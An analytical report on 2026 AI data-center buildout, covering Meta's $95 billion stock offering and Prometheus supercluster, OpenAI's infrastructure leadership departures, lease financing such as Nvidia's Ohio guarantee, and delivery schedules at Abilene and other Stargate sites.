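On October 26 Meta announced that it would sell up to $95 billion of stock. Almazora (2026), in *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*, calls this the largest equity raise in its history. The sale has several parts:

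- Meta offered $22.5 billion of ordinary shares through forward sale agreements. In such an agreement, the company fixes the terms at the start but can deliver the shares and collect the money later.
- It offered $12.5 billion of securities that will turn into ordinary shares in August 2029.
- It plans to sell up to $60 billion more in small amounts on the stock market, starting early in 2027. These will be new shares without voting rights, according to Hoffman (2026), in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*.

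The chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of the shares, as Deutscher (2026), in *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock*, reports. All three sell equipment for AI data centers, so some of their money could come back to them as orders. (Deutscher also writes that the banks may buy 3.375 billion extra ordinary shares. That must mean $3.375 billion worth, since Meta has only about 2.5 billion shares in total.)

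News coverage presented the whole sale as a way to pay for AI, but Meta said the $12.5 billion part was for "general corporate purposes". Almazora notes that the nonvoting shares would also give Zuckerberg a way to cover a possible California wealth tax, presumably by letting him sell shares without giving up votes. Five days before the sale, Meta apparently had no definite plan to raise money with the shares, according to a Chinese summary of its October earnings call, 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026).

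The $95 billion sale is far larger than the $2.1 billion shortfall, so Meta must be preparing for later years. As a rough estimate, 20 GW would cost $1 trillion at the $50 billion per gigawatt implied by Stargate's targets. Spread over 2026 to 2030, that is $200 billion a year, well above the 2026 budget and above all the cash Meta's operations generated in 2025. Meta might build for less, and partners would cover part of the cost, but "tens of gigawatts" would still be hard to pay for from cash flow alone.

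The investor Michael Burry had warned of this on the day Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute. "Watch ROIC crash," he wrote, referring to return on invested capital, the profit a company earns relative to the money invested in it. The third-quarter results give his warning some support. Without the settlement, operating income would have risen about 11% from a year earlier, while capital expenditure rose 80%. But it is too early to say what the return will be, because many of the new data centers had not yet opened.

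Meta still differs from OpenAI in that it has a very profitable business to fall back on if AI demand disappoints. Over the first nine months of 2026, its operations brought in about $97 billion, enough to cover the $86 billion it spent on capital projects without outside money. Selling shares doesn't distinguish the two companies, since OpenAI had raised $122 billion from investors that spring.

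### Prometheus

More is known about Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, than about any other large Meta site. Meta calls it a "supercluster", meaning a very large group of AI chips that work together as one machine. Four Meta engineers described it in *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), an October 19 post on the company's engineering blog.

In 2024 New Albany was a conventional data center site that handled web traffic. Meta has since converted it into a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, housed in older data centers, newer ones designed for AI, and structures that Meta can put up quickly. Miles of optical fiber connect the buildings. Spreading a cluster over existing buildings makes the network harder to design, but it is faster than building one enormous hall.

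Most of the chips are in groups of 72. Each group acts as a single unit because its chips can exchange data much faster with one another than with chips in other groups. One of the two Nvidia systems at the site splits each group across two racks of 36 chips each. Vera Rubin chips were due to arrive soon. A closed-loop system recirculates liquid to cool the equipment.

Reliability is one of the main difficulties at this size, because a fault in one machine can slow or stop an entire training run. Lee and colleagues report about one interruption for every 47,000 GPU hours while Meta trained its Muse Wonder models. One GPU hour is one chip running for one hour, so at that rate a hypothetical run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every 28 minutes.

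Meta has since improved the figure to more than 54,000. At that rate, a run on a million chips would be interrupted about every three minutes. Despite interruptions, Meta kept "goodput", the share of computing time that produces useful progress, above 85% in the first stage of training and above 90% in the later reinforcement learning stage, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Software that recovers from chip failures every half hour can also cope with an occasional power cut, which supports Keith Heyde's choice of a lower uptime target for OpenAI's training sites.

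Lee and colleagues say that the first phase is complete and that Prometheus will eventually have about a million chips. They call Prometheus "gigawatt-scale" but give no exact power figure. OpenAI's Norwegian plan allows for 2.3 kW per chip. At that rate, a million chips would need about 2.3 GW, and the several hundred thousand already installed would need at least 460 MW, more than the first two buildings at Abilene could supply.

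### Hyperion, El Paso and Meta's total capacity

Prometheus is one of four superclusters Meta has planned, each with more than 1 GW of capacity, according to Deutscher's October article. Hyperion is the largest at 5 GW. Meta broke ground there around the start of 2025 and plans 11 buildings, with ten new power plants to supply them. Meta plans 1 GW of capacity at its El Paso site.

The four superclusters have a combined planned capacity of a little over 8 GW. Meta does not appear to have published its total operating capacity, so it can't be compared directly with the 1.9 GW that OpenAI reported for the end of 2025. Meta also has many older data centers, which mostly serve its apps, and it rents more capacity from cloud companies. The planned 8 GW is less than half of 20 GW, the lowest reading of "tens of gigawatts", so Meta will need much more land and power before 2030 if Zuckerberg meant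 the promise literally.

No known source credits any of this to Hoeschele, Hemani or Saharan. Work on the sites running in 2026 had begun before they arrived. Meta began converting New Albany about two years before the October article, and it used the first phase of Prometheus to train its Muse models. The first, Muse Spark, came out the same week the three men's departures from OpenAI became public, so at least part of the cluster was probably working by then.

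The BlackRock venture is the most likely exception, since Meta announced it in July and it involved the kind of negotiation the three had done at OpenAI. But financing partnerships were Powell McCormick's responsibility, and talks over a gigawatt site may well have started before April. The effects of hiring deal-makers generally take years to appear. Sachin Katti estimated that construction takes about three years, so a site the three helped secure in mid-2026 would open around 2029.

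### Selling computing capacity to others

On July 1, 2026, Bloomberg and CNBC reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta planned to rent out computing capacity it didn't need. *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell 13.9% in response, and those in a competitor, Nebius, fell 17%. Investors evidently thought Meta could become a serious rival. Bloomberg added that Meta hadn't decided whether to sell raw capacity or access to AI models running on its machines.

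Zuckerberg confirmed part of this four weeks later on the company's earnings call. Meta (2026) lists "potentially selling compute directly" among its opportunities with business customers. Zuckerberg also said that Meta was getting many offers for compute "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". If so, the plan gives Meta some protection against overbuilding, because it could rent out excess capacity and, at mid-2026 prices, make a profit.

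The protection is weakest if demand for AI falls, which is when Meta would need it most. Meta and everyone else would have spare machines at the same time, and the premium would vanish. The high offers of July came when compute was scarce, so they don't show what it will be worth in 2029.

It is also unclear how much computing capacity Meta has to spare. It still buys capacity from outside cloud companies, and rising payments to them helped push up its costs in the second quarter. By October its new personal assistant, also called Muse, needed so much computing power that Meta had not yet released it worldwide, according to the Chinese summary of that month's earnings call. At that time, Zuckerberg spoke mainly about selling access to models and business services, which earn more per chip than renting out raw capacity. Meta was already selling access to its models by July, but it does not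 appear to have named any customer for raw capacity.

### Meta's other recruits

In the summer of 2025, Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI for its Superintelligence Labs. The best known is Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT and became the Labs' chief scientist. After the April hires in 2026, Meta also hired Dave Brown from Amazon Web Services, where he had run computing services that Amazon rents to other companies.

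Zhao and the other researchers design and train models, while Hoeschele and Hemani arranged OpenAI's supply of compute by negotiating with cloud companies. Brown had worked on the sellers' side of such deals, at the largest of those companies. Judging from his old job, he is well suited to a business that rents out computing capacity, but he could also work on Meta's own enormous data centers.

In May 2026, a month after hiring the three Stargate leaders, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. Pay still rose, and in July its finance chief, Susan Li, attributed the increase to technical hires, "particularly AI talent".

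Meta publicized its hiring of researchers in 2025. Zuckerberg himself announced Zhao's appointment, and the names of the others were soon widely known. Meta has never announced the hiring of Hoeschele, Hemani or Saharan. This may only be because companies usually give little attention to people who negotiate power and chip contracts, but it makes the careers of the three from Stargate much harder for outsiders to follow than those of the researchers.

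## OpenAI's data-center organization after April 2026

In November 2025, Peter Hoeschele, Keith Heyde and Chris Malone ran most of OpenAI's data-center work under its president, Greg Brockman. By November 2026, all three had left, and Sachin Katti, whom OpenAI had hired to oversee the work, had given up his post. Over the same period, OpenAI expanded its plans, adding an 8 GW project in Ohio and reportedly raising its forecast of compute spending through 2030 to about $750 billion.

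### Heyde and Malone

Heyde joined OpenAI from Meta in November 2024, two months before the Stargate announcement. At Meta he had coordinated supplies for its first cluster of 100,000 AI chips, according to DCD. At OpenAI he led the search for Stargate sites across the United States, according to Torre News' *This Meta alum has spent 10 months leading OpenAI's nationwide hunt...* (2025). His title was director of industrial compute and physical infrastructure, according to *Keith H*, a page in The Org's online staff directory.

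The exact date of Heyde's departure is not public. In August 2026 Oladimeji dated it to "earlier this year", around the same time as Hoeschele's. But Nick Saddock had already replaced Heyde when news of OpenAI's reorganization came out in mid-March, so Heyde probably left a few weeks before Hoeschele. Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis both name Anuj Saharan as the third person who went to Meta, with Hoeschele and Hemani. One passage in Constantin could be read as saying it was Heyde, whose earlier job at Meta may have caused the confusion.

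Malone's exit is better documented. Anissa Gardizy, by then at the Wall Street Journal, first reported it on Monday, August 24, and OpenAI confirmed it to Bloomberg the same day. Hess writes that Malone had left the week before, after about 17 months at the company. Neither he nor OpenAI gave a reason. According to TechRadar, OpenAI said it had recently reorganized its infrastructure group "to support the scale and pace of our work" and still had an experienced data-center team.

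### The new leadership

Three people took over Malone's responsibilities:

- **Uday Ruddarraju**, chief technology officer of compute, led the data-center team. He had been head of infrastructure engineering at Elon Musk's xAI, where he worked on training the Grok 3 model on 100,000 chips, and joined OpenAI in July 2025.
- **Brent Mayo**, also from xAI, ran building and delivery.
- **Spas Lazarov**, a former director at Apple, led data-center engineering.

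TechRadar adds a fourth person, an unnamed chief technology officer for computing capacity. This was Ruddarraju, who had announced the job on LinkedIn in July. *Uday Ruddaraju Appointed CTO, Compute At Microsoft-Backed OpenAI* (Kulkarni, 2026) reported his announcement a month before Malone left.

All three new managers worked under Katti at first, but he is no longer in charge. On October 14, Bloomberg reported that Ruddarraju would lead both compute and infrastructure. Katti wrote on LinkedIn that he was leaving "to build something new" and would advise OpenAI after his last day, November 15. Kumar (2026) quotes the post at length in *Sachin Katti leaving OpenAI "to build something new"*.

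Ruddarraju told Bloomberg that Katti had done "an incredible job maintaining the commercial partnerships", and that he himself would now have to spend more time on the commercial side. Hoeschele had been responsible for those partnerships until April. OpenAI does not appear to have named a direct successor to Hoeschele, and the remark suggests that Katti took on at least part of the work. If so, the partners' senior contact at OpenAI changed twice in about seven months. But the business managers below Katti kept their jobs, so many of the people who dealt with suppliers daily probably stayed the same.

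### Leasing a whole data center

The Journal also reported in August that OpenAI was reviving projects in which it would lease entire facilities. OpenAI had already given up building its own data centers for the time being, and The Information reported in March that it would rent more servers from cloud companies instead. Leasing a whole building brings OpenAI closer to ownership than renting servers does, although The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing* describes the leasing plans as a move away from construction.

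The terms of the new projects are mostly unpublished. The table shows how the two arrangements usually divide the work and the risk.

| | Renting servers from a cloud company | Leasing a whole data center |
|---|---|---|
| Who finances the building | The cloud company or its landlord | The developer, which borrows against the tenant's promise to pay rent |
| Who installs the chips | The cloud company | The tenant, or a company it brings in |
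| Who bears the cost of delay | Mostly the cloud company | The developer until handover, then the tenant |
| Who pays for unused space or machines | The customer, for what it has reserved | The tenant, for the whole lease |

Individual contracts can differ. For instance, OpenAI reportedly shares the cost of delays at its Oracle sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), an April 17 survey of the American sites, projected that SoftBank would own the machines inside the data center that OpenAI leases in Milam County, Texas.

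Delay is more complicated for a tenant than for a cloud customer because someone must still install and connect the computers after the building is finished. Vantage, which is developing a site for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, promised the first building for late 2026. Epoch AI notes that this is when the tenant takes over the building, and that the computers will start running later.

A tenant that buys its own chips can also lose money before the developer hands over the building. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page last updated on November 1, puts the cost of one building there, including its equipment, at $3.9 billion. If $3 billion of this is for chips that stay useful for five years, each month they wait for a late building wastes $50 million of their value, though the developer may owe the tenant compensation.

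In return, the tenant gets more say over the design and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Lenders must also trust the tenant to pay rent for many years, and OpenAI had trouble getting that trust in 2025.

### Ohio, Georgia and the $750 billion forecast

Nvidia helped OpenAI with that problem in Ohio, where OpenAI is to lease an 8 GW campus, nearly seven times the size of the original Abilene site, from SB Energy. Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion of the lease and power payments, according to an Axios report, cited by Constantin, on a securities filing. The Next Web had mentioned talks about a $250 billion guarantee.

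The $105 billion that TechRadar describes as financing is a guarantee, so Nvidia pays only if OpenAI doesn't. Lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit, much as they relied on Oracle's in Abilene, and Nvidia gets a large customer for its chips.

The guarantee probably doesn't cover the whole campus for the whole lease. Spread over 20 years and 8 GW, $105 billion comes to about $660 million per gigawatt a year. That would only just cover 6% interest on $11 billion of buildings, with nothing left for power or repaying the loans. A partial guarantee would also fit the law firm Kirkland & Ellis's statement that Nvidia was supporting part of the project.

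Less is known about the planned $30 billion site in Georgia. Constantin calls it the first site that OpenAI designed and led itself, but it may not be a first-party data center, since OpenAI also designed the Milam County site, which SB Energy owns. The Georgia site's size is also hard to infer from its price, because at the costs per gigawatt used for Stargate, $30 billion would pay for about 0.6 GW with chips or 3 GW of buildings without them.

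Katti wrote in October that during his year at OpenAI the company had "secured double-digit gigawatts of new compute capacity" in Ohio, Georgia and elsewhere. The Ohio campus alone would account for most of 10 GW. This capacity is committed, and little of it can have been running when he wrote.

The $750 billion forecast comes from news reports, and OpenAI does not appear to have published it. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported in *OpenAI数据中心负责人离职 高管接连出走引发关注* (2026) that OpenAI had raised its expected compute spending through 2030 from about $600 billion to about $750 billion. Oladimeji also gives the $750 billion figure, but Kumar still used $600 billion in mid-October.

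If the higher number is right, OpenAI expects to spend an average of $150 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, slightly more than the upper end of Meta's 2026 capital expenditure budget. The $150 billion increase in OpenAI's five-year total may not buy a quarter more compute. Meta attributed most of its own increase that spring to higher component prices, and OpenAI's suppliers buy many of the same components.

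### Turnover in the rest of the company

The infrastructure managers left during a year of many senior departures at OpenAI. Published counts differ because they cover different periods and people.

Business Insider counted 13 senior departures in 2026 up to August 21, and TechRadar added Malone as the fourteenth. The Next Web counts seven senior people "gone or replaced" since April, including Malone, but identifies only six:

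- Kevin Weil, the former product chief, who left in April.
- The head of safety, who left in July when OpenAI merged safety back into research.
- Fidji Simo, who oversaw much of the core business and stepped down in July after medical leave.
- Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, who announced in August that he was leaving after eight years.
- Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, whom OpenAI replaced in August after less than a year.
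- Malone.

Hoeschele, Hemani and Saharan are missing from this list, although they also left in April. 财联社 mentions four departures that month but names no one, so it is unclear whether its four include any of them. These counts cannot be added together, and none comes with the total number of senior managers at OpenAI, so it is unclear what share fourteen exits would represent.

The reasons people gave also varied. Simo wanted to focus on managing a chronic illness. Lightcap told colleagues that he believed in OpenAI "more than ever" and wanted to help from outside, according to Fortune (2026). Brockman said he didn't find the number of departures very unusual, and that OpenAI's fame meant "every departure gets scrutinized". He had an obvious interest in calming investors, but his point about attention is fair, since few newspapers would report that a less famous company had lost its head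 of data centers.

In June OpenAI filed confidentially with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission for a stock listing. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would go public in 2027 "or sooner", though it had originally aimed for 2026. Before going public, it will have to publish a prospectus, which should show more clearly how firm its compute commitments are.

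### Could the departures slow construction?

The Next Web sees the departures as a cause for concern. It argues that a company can replace a sales chief within a few months, but a data-center program depends on relationships with utilities, planning authorities, builders and grid operators. Individuals hold those relationships, and the wait for a grid connection can last years. A new manager may inherit the same contract but not know which promises a utility takes seriously, or whom to call when a transformer is late.

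Two OpenAI job advertisements support parts of this argument. *GPT Infrastructure Lead* asks for someone to push construction firms, equipment makers and utilities "toward aggressive timelines". OpenAI evidently thinks its own staff can make partners work faster. *Strategic Compute Capacity Planning Lead* describes a job that includes turning capacity planning from "an ad hoc process" into a repeatable one. When planning is ad hoc, much of the knowledge is in people's heads, and the company loses it when they leave.

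The second advertisement also weakens the case a little. Bloomberg's sources blamed OpenAI's changing forecasts for the failure of the Abilene expansion, which happened before the three left, so keeping them would not necessarily have fixed the planning.

The departures are likely to have little immediate effect. OpenAI's partners had signed the main contracts and were building the data centers. By April, Katti had been in place for five months and Ruddarraju for nine. Hoeschele and Hemani mostly worked on deals, so their absence should affect future contracts more than buildings already under construction. Heyde and Malone were more involved in construction and design, but Saddock had taken over from Heyde, and Malone shared his job with Adrian Caulfield from March.

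OpenAI also kept making deals. The Ohio agreement, probably its largest for a single site, became public four months after Hoeschele left. Talks may have begun while he was there, and nobody outside the company knows whether he would have obtained better terms. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because a company that loses good negotiators may pay more rent or miss a site it never announced, and neither would show up in construction schedules.

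### Announced and delivered capacity in Abilene

The Next Web suggests watching whether announced sites fall behind schedule. Abilene is the best test so far because Oracle has handed over most of it and the site's dates are fairly well documented.

| Abilene buildings | Earlier schedule | Reported or estimated result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | March 2026, in building permits | Running by late May, on Epoch AI's estimate |
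| 5 and 6 | Mid-2026 | Delivered by September 10, according to Oracle |
| 7 and 8 | Mid-2026 | Running by about November 1, on Epoch AI's estimate |

The date for buildings 3 and 4 may be too early. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, reported in its article *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its Competitors'* that the buildings were still not online in June.

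Oracle's figure is the firmest. Its co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, told investors on September 10 that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, to its customer. He gave no date for the last two, but Epoch AI estimated their dates by comparing satellite images. Building 8 looked about as far along in March as building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch AI assumed it would also need seven more months. But Epoch AI's own timeline shows building 3 starting operation in late May, which is eight months after September. Using eight months would move the estimate for building 8 to late November.

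The eight buildings together supply 824 MW to their computers, or 103 MW each, out of the 1.2 GW the whole site draws. The 200 MW that early reports gave for each of the first two buildings was therefore almost certainly their combined total.

Abilene missed the mid-2026 target by about four months, if Epoch AI's November estimate is right. It probably met the end-of-2026 target that the Associated Press reported in March.

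The departures probably did not cause the delay. Buildings 3 and 4 had already missed their March date when Hoeschele left. They looked complete in a satellite image from March 24, but Oracle said on April 22 that 200 MW was running, which implies that only the first two buildings were in use. The delay seems to have occurred during equipment installation or startup, which at Abilene was mainly the responsibility of Crusoe and Oracle.

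Epoch AI estimates that two buildings came into use in the roughly seven months before April 9, and six in the seven months after. Builders were already working on all six before the three leaders left, which shows that a project can keep going for at least half a year on contracts and plans that former managers helped to arrange. The faster pace therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI was better off without the three.

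A comparison with Amazon suggests that power is a bigger problem than staffing. Amazon began building a data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, around the time work started in Abilene. The Indiana site passed 1 GW in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much, according to Cleanview. Amazon used the electricity grid, while Crusoe built a gas power plant. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Stanford students that its data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. That is nearly twice the cost implied by his 2025 estimate for Abilene.

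Even after these delays, Abilene ranks third among known AI data centers by power for computers, according to Epoch AI, behind SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis (1,246 MW) and New Carlisle (1,037 MW). Meta's Prometheus is fourth with 676 MW, so OpenAI still has access to a larger single site than Meta does.

These comparisons rely on estimates that may be wrong. Epoch AI infers capacity largely from the cooling equipment it can see from above, which shows what a building could support but not always whether the computers are on. In its April survey, Epoch AI estimated that four Abilene buildings were running. After a statement from Oracle five days later, it revised the number to two.

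### The other sites

Most of the other Stargate sites are too far from completion to test the claim. In April, Epoch AI found construction or land clearing at all six but no operating capacity, and expected five to be complete at the end of 2028. It gave no date for the sixth, in Lordstown, Ohio.

The Milam County and Lordstown sites were behind schedule before the departures could have affected them. The partners had aimed for the two sites to reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, by about March 2027. A week after the three men's exits became public, Epoch AI expected Milam County to be complete only in late 2028 and saw no large data center under construction in Lordstown. The first Milam County building was due by October 2026, according to regulatory filings, but most of the site would come later.

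New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline for the Stargate site in March 2026, and environmental groups asked federal regulators for more time for public comment. Cleanview warned that this could delay the project by years. When updated in September, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still forecast completion at the end of 2028, as it had in April. An unchanged forecast more than two years ahead is weak evidence that the project is on time, because a power problem may not affect the buildings until they are nearly ready.

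The Shackelford County site, called Frontier, needed a gas plant more than twice as large as the 709 MW one its power supplier, VoltaGrid, first had a permit to build. Texas stopped approving such plants for data centers for two months in the fall of 2026. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW...* (Thomas, 2026) reported that VoltaGrid received a permit on November 19 for 620 gas engines with a capacity of nearly 2.6 GW.

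Someone with good contacts at a state agency might speed up a permit, but probably could not have ended an industry-wide pause. Another pause is possible. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, said during her campaign that she would stop all data-center permits until the state had new safeguards. VoltaGrid already has its permit for Frontier, but a new pause could delay any OpenAI project in Texas that still needs a permit.
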